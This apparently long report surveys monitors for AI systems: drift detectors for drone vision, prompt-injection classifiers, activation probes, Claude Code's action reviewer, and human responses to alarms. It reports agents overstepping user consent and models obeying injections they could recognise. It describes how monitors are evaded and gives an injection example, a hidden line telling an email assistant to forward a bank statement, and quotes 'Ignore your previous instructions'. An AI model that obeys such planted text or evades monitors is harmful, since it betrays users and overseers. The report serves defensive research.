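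For example, suppose a monitor compares each hour's images with those of the hour before. If the images alternate every minute between two kinds of scene, each hour contains the same mix, so the monitor detects none of these changes. Comparing each hour with a fixed reference sample would help if the sample contained only one of the two kinds, but then the monitor would also raise alarms at every change of season.

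Engineers often update a monitor's baseline from recent data so that seasonal changes, such as autumn leaves, don't set off false alarms. This exposes the monitor to a slower attack, in which someone who can influence the data shifts them a little at a time until the monitor classifies the attack as normal. Periodic checks against an old reference sample that nobody can alter limit how far an attacker can shift the baseline.

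*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) identifies a more general cause, which is that most drift detectors treat drift as unrelated to the model in use, while an attacker chooses changes for their effect on that model. A monitor that gives equal weight to a hundred features may barely respond to a change in the two that matter. One remedy is to watch for changes in the cases where the model is uncertain, but the paper warns that an attacker can also exploit a general-purpose monitor of this kind.

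#### Flooding it with false alarms

An attacker can also make a monitor raise too many alarms. Printed patches are cheap, so someone who knows that a drone has a patch detector could lay dozens of them beside the road, well away from any truck. The detector would be right that the patches are there, but the alarms would be useless because the patches hide nothing. If the operator needs ten seconds to check the raw video after each alert, six alerts a minute would take up all of the operator's time.

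The damage depends largely on how the system responds to an alarm. If an alarm only prompts the operator to glance at the video, a flood of alarms wastes the operator's time and may teach them to ignore alerts. But if an alarm ends the flight, an attacker can ground the drone with a single sheet of paper and no longer needs to hide the truck. Filters that block suspicious text sent to a language model are open to the same abuse. Someone who can add text to a shared document may be able to insert a passage that the filter rejects, which would block honest requests that include the document.

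Attackers can also overload some defences. When AdROD's extra models switch on, its speed falls from 69 frames a second to an average of 14, or about 5 if all ten versions have to run. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, this form of AdROD missed more stops when the car updated its view only 5 to 10 times a second. An attacker who kept setting off the defence could therefore slow the car's reactions to everything else on the road. Switching the extra models off after repeated failure limits the slowdown, but an attack that can beat all ten then faces no further defence.

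Designers can reduce the effect of flooding by combining repeated alarms from one place into a single alert and by keeping the first response light. However, combined alerts may hide a real truck among the decoys, and a light response may be too little against a real attack.

### Telling an attack from natural drift

Many monitors can't distinguish an attack from natural drift, because they measure how unusual an input is and either one can make an input unusual. Wu and colleagues say AdROD's final warning may mean that an attack has succeeded or that the defence started up by mistake, so it doesn't even show whether anything is wrong.

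Other evidence can help to distinguish an attack from a natural cause such as fog. Fog affects the whole image, every drone in the area and every vision model, while an adversarial patch affects one spot and works best on the model it was designed for. Natural drift also doesn't depend on the model. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier, so it should change when engineers change the classifier. If errors disappear after an update and return a week later in a new form, an attacker is the more likely explanation. This evidence takes weeks to gather, which is too late to help the operator.

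MindfuL's approach could give a quicker answer. If performance falls in conditions that would explain it, such as darkness or heavy rain, the cause is probably natural. If the network behaves oddly in conditions it normally handles well, an attack becomes more likely, though a broken sensor or a new type of vehicle would have much the same effect. An attacker could also wait for bad weather so that the monitor would misclassify the attack as a natural failure.

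Attacks and natural changes can also occur together and make each other worse. When Kumar and Agarwal added moderate random noise to patched images, the patches' success rate against one common classifier rose from 7 per cent to about 30 per cent. A monitor that had to label such an image as either "noise" or "attack" would miss one of the two problems.

The operator's next step often doesn't depend on the cause. Whether fog or an adversarial patch has made the bounding boxes unreliable, the operator should search the raw video by eye. At that moment, an alert that shows which part of the picture is in doubt and which fallback is recommended is more useful than a guess at the cause.

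The cause of the errors matters more when deciding what to do next. Errors from fog fall more or less at random, so a second pass on a clearer day will find most of the missed trucks. An attack causes errors on the trucks that somebody wanted to hide, and a second pass with the same camera and model may miss them again, so the commander needs to know to use a different sensor. Engineers also need to know the cause, because they usually correct drift by retraining on recent data, and if an attacker has tampered with those data, retraining builds the attack into the next model.

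Mistaking fog for an attack could send troops to search an empty valley, while missing a real attack because it looks like fog leaves the attacker free to continue. The reasonable course is to warn the operator that the boxes are unreliable before diagnosing the cause, and to pass the evidence about the cause to people who have time to compare it across flights.

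## Tests of monitors for language models and AI agents

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every input to a drone monitor is a picture of the ground, but a language model accepts any text, so its monitor has no narrow range of normal inputs to compare a new one with. The sentence "Ignore your previous instructions" is an attack in a supplier's email but ordinary in a lecture on computer security.

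Many language models also work as agents, using tools to search a mailbox, run a command or make a payment. Someone with no contact with the user can plant instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The agent may follow the instructions within seconds, before anyone checks them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

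### One email and four monitors

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread email. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter, but a line in white type on a white background tells the reader to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The worker can't see the line, but the model reads it like any other text. Four kinds of monitor could raise an alarm:

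1. Before the model reads the email, a classifier on incoming text scores how much it resembles an injection.
2. While the model reads and writes, a probe scores its internal activity for signs that something is wrong.
3. When the model tries to send the bank statement, a fixed rule on tool calls can stop it, for instance by requiring approval for any attachment that leaves the company.
4. At the same moment, a second model can compare the action with the worker's request. Summarising email doesn't require sending anyone a bank statement.

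The last two monitors can't help if the hidden line tells the assistant to describe the supplier's new bank details as genuine, because the assistant then makes no suspicious tool call. The worker may believe the false summary and pay the wrong account.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack a defended email assistant, to show that an email attack has to get through several stages. The assistant had to retrieve the email, the attack had to get past the defences, and the assistant had to call the right tool with the right destination and content. Only 0.814 per cent of attempts in the first phase and 0.337 per cent in the second passed every stage. A monitor that always predicted failure would be more than 99 per cent accurate on these data but would miss every successful attack. The low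 success rates are not very reassuring, because even the lower one is about one success in 300 attempts, and sending 300 emails costs almost nothing.

### How often injection detectors are wrong

The classifiers on incoming text are usually small models that engineers can add without changing the agent. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of them on the text that tools return to an agent, such as calendar entries and payment records. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two simulated environments without running a language model, so every result was harmless. He then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled the results that changed as injected.

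The first environment, AgentDojo, covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and the second, τ-bench, covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu also used BIPIA, an older test set of emails, tables and programming answers. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate at its usual threshold, but its detection rate at a threshold Liu reset to give a false alarm rate of 1 per cent on each test set.

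| Detector | False alarms, ordinary text | False alarms, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 2% | 53% | 95% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on BIPIA's emails, tables and answers, but not on the attacks in Liu's main test. They had also trained it on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught 52 per cent of the results containing those 53 attacks and 56 per cent of those containing the other nine, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was different. The Horizon-Labs detector,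 which did best in both agent environments, had been trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions.

False alarms also depend on the form of the text. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 3.8 per cent of ordinary text (software documentation, business emails and educational web pages) but 30 per cent of harmless AgentDojo results and 67 per cent of those from τ-bench. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message saying only that a password had changed. If every false alarm ended a task, PIGuard would have stopped 60 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. (An attacker who wants to block work can cause false alarms deliberately, as with the decoy patches beside the road.)

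Even with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, nearly all alarms would be false if injections were as rare as the manipulated images considered earlier, at 1 in 10,000. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo at its usual threshold, but that test included only 339 harmless results, so the outcome is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9 per cent. On the 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench, its false alarm rate was 0.7 per cent. An attacker who knew which detector was in use would lower all these detection rates, so Liu treats them as upper limits.

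Harmless text about security is especially hard to classify. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors, including three they trained themselves. One had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. None of the three, at any threshold, had both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent or less on these prompts. Training on extra harmless examples that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but many remained on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts, so the false alarm rate for everyday traffic should be much lower, though a company's security staff would encounter such text daily. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that false alarms interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the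 safeguard.

Using a large general model as the detector doesn't solve the problem. In the tests of web pages in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false alarm rate of the frontier models, at 3.8 to 4.8 per cent, with an F1 score of 84 to 87 per cent. A dedicated detector with 0.8 billion parameters had an F1 score of 93 to 98 per cent, with false alarm rates between 1.4 and 7.4 per cent. The effect that Liu found with PIGuard could partly explain its lead, if its training pages resembled the test pages. Images add another difficulty. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, detected 94 per cent of one kind of attack in screenshots and none of another.

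*BrowseSafe++* also found that in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that injection when asked separately to look for attacks. A model that can recognise an attack may therefore still obey it, which is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe uses the numbers that the model already computes at each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that this takes much less computation than having another language model read the full text. A probe can also raise an alarm before the model writes the harmful text. Research cited in *Undercurrent* (2026) found that a probe could detect a model with a backdoor from a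 single pattern in its activity. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can design a backdoor to be much harder to find.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that detects people using a model to attack computers. It replaces the simple weighted sum with a small network that carries information forward from token to token, and its developers trained it on long records of agents at work. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system can steer the model towards a safe answer. If the model then refuses or offers harmless help, the score should fall and the answer can continue. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than it would be if the system ended the conversation.

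A monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, as does one that scores every video frame. If each token had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of a false alarm, 18 per cent of harmless 2,000-token answers would trigger at least one. A threshold chosen for single tokens can therefore be far too loose for whole answers.

Running a probe in a busy service is also difficult because the servers process pieces of many users' requests together, and the software must track which activity belongs to which request. *Undercurrent* does this tracking and offers two ways to run a probe. An inline probe can stop an answer but may slow it down, while an asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and may raise its alarm only after the agent has acted, for example by sending an email.

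Probes could become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

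A model can also assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking for a judgement of whether the conversation is harmful, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. Because the assessment comes after the answer, it is better suited to finding repeated misuse than to stopping a single email.

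### Reviewing what an agent is about to do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two monitors for Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A detector checks what the agent's tools return, and a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. Built-in rules let through actions that cause little harm or are easy to undo, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.

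The second model reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the second model to a bad decision, and removes tool results because injections arrive in them. In the email example, the second model would not see the hidden line, but it would still detect that the user had not asked for the bank statement to be sent anywhere.

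The review starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. The same model then reasons more carefully about anything the check flagged.

| Test | First check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

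The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. On average, the monitor would wrongly block one in every 250 harmless actions. The miss rate of 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In those cases an agent went further than its user wanted, and no attacker was involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

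### What the user is shown

Designers can have a system respond to a suspected attack by notifying the user, asking for approval or stopping the task. In auto mode, the first warning goes to the agent instead of a person. If the detector flags a web page, the system adds a warning to the text that the agent reads. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The system stops and asks the user only after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, it ends the task. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the user may never learn of an attempted attack.

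Under its older method, Claude Code asked users for approval before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93 per cent of the requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove users were careless. A controlled experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The programmer Simon Willison writes that, partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent.

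Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report, reports that people stopped 143 of the commands and auto mode stopped 937. People caught 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, or about 5 per cent, so asking them to check everything it had passed would have added very little. Their catch rate also fell with repetition, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

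Anthropic has an interest in the result because it makes auto mode, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. The experiment also tested requests that appeared whether or not anything was suspicious, and an alert that appears only when a monitor has found something might get more attention. Claude Code's usage figures, which Wallstreetcn also reports, give slight support to this idea. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude asks them to approve but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may be wrong more often.

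Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly requested. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model rated the severity.

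Letting users decide some matters in advance can make requests rarer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets up a comparison over 18 actions in a simulated day. Some participants approve or deny every action, some are asked only when the assistant is unsure, and others first write standing rules for it to follow.

### Silent changes in a hosted model

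Many organisations use a model hosted on a provider's computers. The provider can replace the model, compress it to save money or change its settings without telling customers. A customer's monitor of incoming text won't detect these changes because they don't affect that text. The customer can instead send the same test prompts on a schedule and check whether the answers still come from the same distribution.

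*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detects changes in language model services by tracking the probabilities that some of them report for each possible token. These probabilities reveal small changes that would not show in the chosen words. The monitor queried each service hourly and compared the latest 24 results with the previous 24. It reported a change only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 services from 7 providers.

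The strict threshold was sensible for a test repeated every hour, especially since some services normally vary a lot. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 flagged changes were real or how many smaller changes the test missed. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. Some providers publish post-mortems after a service gets worse, but customers can't count on one for every change.

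Most services don't report token probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) uses only the text of the answers. It measures features of the text and compares old and new answers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It also tests mixtures of answers from two models, as occur when a provider switches models during the test. Mixing makes detection much harder. If the largest gap between two models' distributions of sentence length is 0.3, about 40 answers from each period are enough to lower the threshold to that gap at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If only one new answer in five comes from the new model, the gap shrinks to 0.06, and about 1,000 answers from each period are needed.

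The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs far fewer queries because it looks for prompts for which the model gives two possible next tokens almost equal internal scores. The probability of each token depends on these scores and on a setting called temperature, T. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by Δ, the first token is e^(Δ/T) times as likely as the second. Suppose a slight change to the model moves Δ from 0.01 to −0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share falls from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent, which would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At 0.002, it falls from 99.3 to 0.7 per cent, which can be detected with a handful of answers.

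The method, B3IT, detected small deliberate changes about as well as methods that use token probabilities. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the model's answers. This makes frequent checks affordable, but such a sensitive test will also detect changes that make no difference to the customer. After an alarm, the customer still has to run the model on tasks with known answers to find out whether it has become worse. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep answering them with the old model.

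## How people respond to warnings about an AI system

A monitor's alert improves decisions only if it makes people more sceptical of the AI's wrong outputs without also making them distrust its correct ones. A drone operator who distrusts every bounding box after an alert loses the detector's help on the frames it gets right.

### Warnings that an input is unusual

People who use an AI model often know that it makes mistakes but correct it in the wrong places. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues ran online experiments in which participants could adjust a model's predictions. The best strategy was to make small adjustments when the input resembled the training data and larger ones when it didn't, but participants' adjustments were too similar across the two cases. Suppose a model's predictions are 2 too low on typical inputs and 20 too low on unusual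 ones. Someone who adds 10 to every prediction makes the typical ones worse and corrects only half the error in the unusual ones. Participants who saw a mixture of inputs were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best prediction than those who saw only typical or only unusual inputs.

In a second experiment, participants saw a warning on unusual inputs, an "endorsement" on typical ones, or both. Warnings reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by 35 per cent on average, endorsements by 28 per cent, and the two together by 49 per cent. The messages also helped in a third experiment, where inputs were only slightly outside the range of the training data. The benefit is large for such simple messages, but they probably don't solve the whole problem. If the percentages carried over from one experiment to the other, people who saw both messages would still be 24 to 41 per cent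 further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of input.

The messages in *Warnings and Endorsements* were also correct by design, because the researchers knew which inputs were unusual. A fielded monitor would sometimes warn about typical inputs and endorse unusual ones. Endorsements would be especially risky for a system under attack, because if an attacker's patch evaded the monitor, the monitor would endorse the frame and the operator might check it less carefully than if there were no monitor.

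In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested a confidence score instead of a warning for health apps. They first showed that some medical models fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. One model correctly classified 78.5 per cent of lung recordings from its original dataset but only 2.1 per cent from another. A skin model diagnosed vascular lesions in every photograph of an ordinary face. They then converted the output of an out-of-distribution detector into the score and showed it to users, who trusted results with a high score and disregarded those with a low one.

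Participants also said they were more willing to make medical decisions with the models when they could see the score, which is good only if the score is right. The detectors were more than 95 per cent accurate in most of the tests, but some of the unusual inputs were easy to spot, such as pictures of frogs and lorries given to the skin model.

Physicians seem to want alerts about an AI system more than they benefit from them. Four radiologists and four other physicians tried mock-ups of a system that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. The alerts covered unusual X-rays, very high confidence, very low confidence, and unusual maps of the areas that had influenced the model. The non-radiologists wanted all four, and both groups wanted the high-confidence alert. In a follow-up with 33 radiologists, however, the alerts for high and low confidence improved neither their accuracy nor their experience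 of the system. The follow-up didn't include the alert for unusual X-rays, so its value to specialists is still unknown. Because radiologists read the X-rays themselves, a warning may add little.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tested warnings on a task closer to the drone operator's. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues gave 130 people online sets of 15 animal pictures that a model had labelled as cats or dogs. Participants had 18 seconds to correct each set and lost 25 cents for every wrong label that remained. A yellow border marked low confidence and a green one high confidence. Five labels in every set were wrong, and the monitor marked all five with yellow borders.

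For half the participants, the model's errors were on cats and dogs, and for the other half they were on squirrels and other animals that the model had no category for. The second group reported a better understanding of how the model worked and took 9.1 seconds per correction, compared with 9.6 for the first group. But they corrected an average of 4.25 of the five errors, while the first group corrected 4.57. The two groups thus left 15 and 9 per cent of the errors uncorrected, even though the monitor caught every error and there was a penalty for each mistake.

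Harris and colleagues suggest that people who could easily understand the flags became complacent, though they accept that such a small difference could be due to chance. Some participants instead checked every picture because they didn't trust the model, and so lost the time the flags should have saved. The experiment had no group without flags, so it can't show how much they helped. A military laboratory ran it, but the participants were members of the public sorting pictures of pets, so it is weak evidence about trained operators.

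People sometimes notice unusual cases without a warning. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) asked people to use a model's predictions to help them judge whether defendants would reoffend. Participants were less likely to accept the model's wrong predictions when the defendants were unlike those in its training data. But when the task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, participants agreed with the model more often on unusual biographies than on typical ones. Warnings from a monitor can help most in tasks like the second, where people's instincts about when to trust the model are wrong.

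### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists had studied imperfect alarms for decades before anyone attached monitors to AI models. Most of that work concerns alarms about the world, such as a failing engine or a patient's falling oxygen level, but people probably respond to alerts about an AI in the same ways. Much of the work uses a distinction Meyer introduced between compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on when none does. An operator complies by searching the raw video after every red border, and relies on the monitor by looking away from the video to plan the next leg of the flight because no border has appeared.

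Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured the two separately. Eighty students inspected pictures of products, half of them faulty, and decided which to reject. They first worked alone and then with an aid that showed a red or green bar. A student's readiness to reject is

c = −½ · [z(share of faulty products rejected) + z(share of sound products rejected)]

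where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A lower c means that the student rejects products more readily. Then

compliance = c when working alone − c after a red bar

reliance = c after a green bar − c when working alone

For example, a student who rejects 80 per cent of faulty products and 20 per cent of sound ones has a c of 0. If a red bar raises those figures to 95 and 50 per cent, c falls to −0.82, so compliance is 0.82.

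Wiczorek and Meyer designed the task so that students working alone would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Half the students had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and they would have done best to follow it nearly always. Instead, they trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves and used it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the aid and improved their results. Such feedback is difficult to give in the field, where ground truth is scarce.

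The other students had an aid that was right only 70 per cent of the time, but they used it too, despite feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse because the aid was less accurate than the students. That seems too harsh, because if the aid and the student make independent mistakes, the aid can still settle cases where the student is unsure. Under signal detection theory, the best level of compliance in this task is about 0.5 for the weaker aid and 1.3 for the stronger one, so ignoring the weaker aid would also be a mistake.

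### False alarms and missed problems

False alarms and misses affect operators differently. After many false alarms, operators learn that an alert often means nothing, and they respond slowly or not at all. This drop in compliance is called the cry-wolf effect. After discovering several missed failures, operators learn that silence doesn't mean safety, and their reliance on the system falls. A drone pilot, for example, keeps checking the raw video at the expense of flying. Because lower reliance shows in where people look, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, analysed how pilots divided their visual attention during simulated drone flights.

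On this account, designers can trade compliance against reliance by moving the alarm threshold. An experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) supports this. Student pilots did a task like flying while they watched for other aircraft with the help of alerts. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less but did better at the flying task, probably because a more sensitive alarm misses fewer conflicts, so they could safely ignore the traffic display until the alarm sounded.

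The separation isn't complete, though. When Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and an imperfect alarm, misses appeared to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt performance more overall. One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily, because a false alarm interrupts them and then turns out to be wrong, whereas they notice a miss only if they find the problem some other way. The drone operator will seldom learn about a truck that both the detector and the monitor missed. In the field, people may therefore trust the monitor too little after false alarms and keep trusting it after misses that should have lowered their trust.

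This may not hold in every case. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points to research in which misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally when both were obvious. The consequences of each error also matter, since a train that fails to detect a person on the track may kill someone, while one that brakes for a shadow may only be late. The same paper cites a fault-detection experiment in which missing a fault and highlighting a fault-free area in the same picture did more harm than the two errors did separately. An attack on a drone detector could cause that combination by making it draw boxes round decoys and miss the truck.

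### Are aids below 70 per cent reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon proposed a minimum reliability for a useful alarm in a 2007 review. They fitted a straight line to 35 results from 20 experiments, relating an aid's reliability to its effect on performance. On this line, aids harmed performance below about 70 per cent reliability and improved it above that. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, because they kept depending on a poor aid to save effort for their other tasks. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at about 75 per cent, so it is only approximate.

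In theory no aid should do harm, since people can ignore it. Even an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time raises even odds to 7 to 3, which helps someone who can't decide. When an aid below the 70 per cent crossover does harm, it must therefore be because people spend attention on it or follow it when their own judgement was better. The 70 per cent figure summarises how people behaved in certain laboratory tasks, and better training or a better display might change it.

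It is also a poor standard for monitors of rare problems, because it measures reliability as the share of all cases in which the aid is right. If 1 image in 10,000 is manipulated, the monitor considered earlier is right about 99 per cent of the time and easily meets the standard, even though nearly all its alarms are false. A broken monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

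The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues show the opposite problem. They made the right decision on about 58 per cent of images, which is below the 70 per cent standard, but they caught nearly half the detector's errors. A monitor that accepted everything would catch no errors, yet it would meet the standard with 80 per cent of its decisions right.

An alarm's accuracy and its threshold have separate effects, so one number can't describe it. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) examined both in a drone simulator where software searched for military targets alongside the operator. For a monitor of rare failures, the more useful figures are how many failures it catches, what share of its alarms are correct and how long a person needs to check each alarm. The 70 per cent estimate is still useful as a warning that a weak aid can make a busy person's work worse.

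### Why controllers kept responding and nurses often don't

The cry-wolf effect appears repeatedly in laboratory experiments. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it among working US air traffic controllers, who receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. They examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 of these alerts, of which 45 per cent were false. The proportion of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 per cent between centres.

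Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they missed true alerts or responded more slowly. In many cases the controller had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper by the same team, covers 497 alerts at five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft getting too close. Five facilities are too few to rule out a small effect, and they differ in more than their false alarm rates. Still, a cry-wolf effect as strong as those in some laboratory experiments should have been visible.

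Other records show much higher rates of unhelpful alarms. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates how many US air traffic control alerts were a nuisance, based on their length and controllers' responses. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an expert review of every conflict alert over 11 months in West African upper airspace. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018) gives figures from earlier research in hospitals.

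| Alarm | Share that was unhelpful | What counted as unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| US conflict alerts, 495 examined | 45% | False |
| US conflict alerts on long-distance routes | 62% | Nuisance |
| US low-altitude warnings on long-distance routes | 91% | Nuisance |
| West African conflict alerts | 313 of 315 | False |
| Hospital alarms, 96 to 350 per bed per day | 80 to 99.4% | False or needing no action |

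The rows aren't strictly comparable. An alert about a real conflict that the controller has already resolved is true but can still be a nuisance, and the hospital figures include true alarms that needed no action. Even so, the controllers whom Wickens and colleagues studied had a much better alarm than most nurses have, since about half of its alerts were true. West African controllers received only two true alerts in 11 months, so findings from the American centres may not apply to them.

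The number of alarms matters as well as the share that are false. At 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, a nurse with five patients would hear 240 to 875 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or one every 49 seconds to three minutes. No nurse could investigate all of them and also give out medicine. Manufacturers and hospitals tend to set thresholds low because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, but when every device has a low threshold, staff get more alarms than they can answer.

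Controllers can also check an alert with much less effort. They are already watching the aircraft on radar, and keeping them apart is their main job, so an alert usually concerns something they have in view. A nurse may have to interrupt one patient's care, find out which device is sounding, walk to another patient's room and look up that patient's recent readings. Students in experiments are often in a similar position, because the alarm interrupts a separate task that they also have to do well. Controllers' training and responsibility for lives may also contribute, but they can't fully explain the difference, because nurses have both.

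McFarlane and colleagues tested whether nurses respond faster to alarms that are easier to check. Sixteen nurses worked in a simulated 20-bed hospital unit, each caring for five patients, with and without a wearable device that made alarm information easier to access. The median response time to important alarms fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3 with the device, even though it was not meant to reduce the number of alarms. This suggests that part of what looks like a cry-wolf effect is a reasonable response to alarms that take too long to check. The sample was small, and McFarlane works for Philips, which makes patient monitors.

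Faster warnings don't always lead to better outcomes. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Wearable monitors consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but the effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed. Many hospitals also reported excessive alarms and extra record-keeping. Results depended heavily on how well the monitors fitted into nurses' work.

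A drone operator could be in either position. Checking an alert takes seconds if the raw video is already on the screen and the operator has little else to do. An operator who controls several drones at once, each with its own monitor, is more like the nurse.

### Graded alerts and general warnings

A yes-or-no alarm hides how strong the evidence is. An image that is 10 times as probable under an attack as without one may produce the same red border as an image that is 10,000 times as probable. A graded alert shows some of this difference, for instance by using amber for "possible" and red for "likely", which should let people save their effort for the strongest warnings.

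There is only weak evidence that people use the extra information in graded alerts well. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from adding a third alert level to a two-level system. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave participants both a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was sensitive enough to be right about 93 per cent of the time with a neutral threshold. But participants performed only about as well as predicted by the least efficient model the researchers considered for combining their own judgement with the aid's. Pairs of people combined their judgements much better. Neither result shows that graded alerts are worse than simple ones, but designers shouldn't expect that displaying a probability will be enough to produce good decisions.

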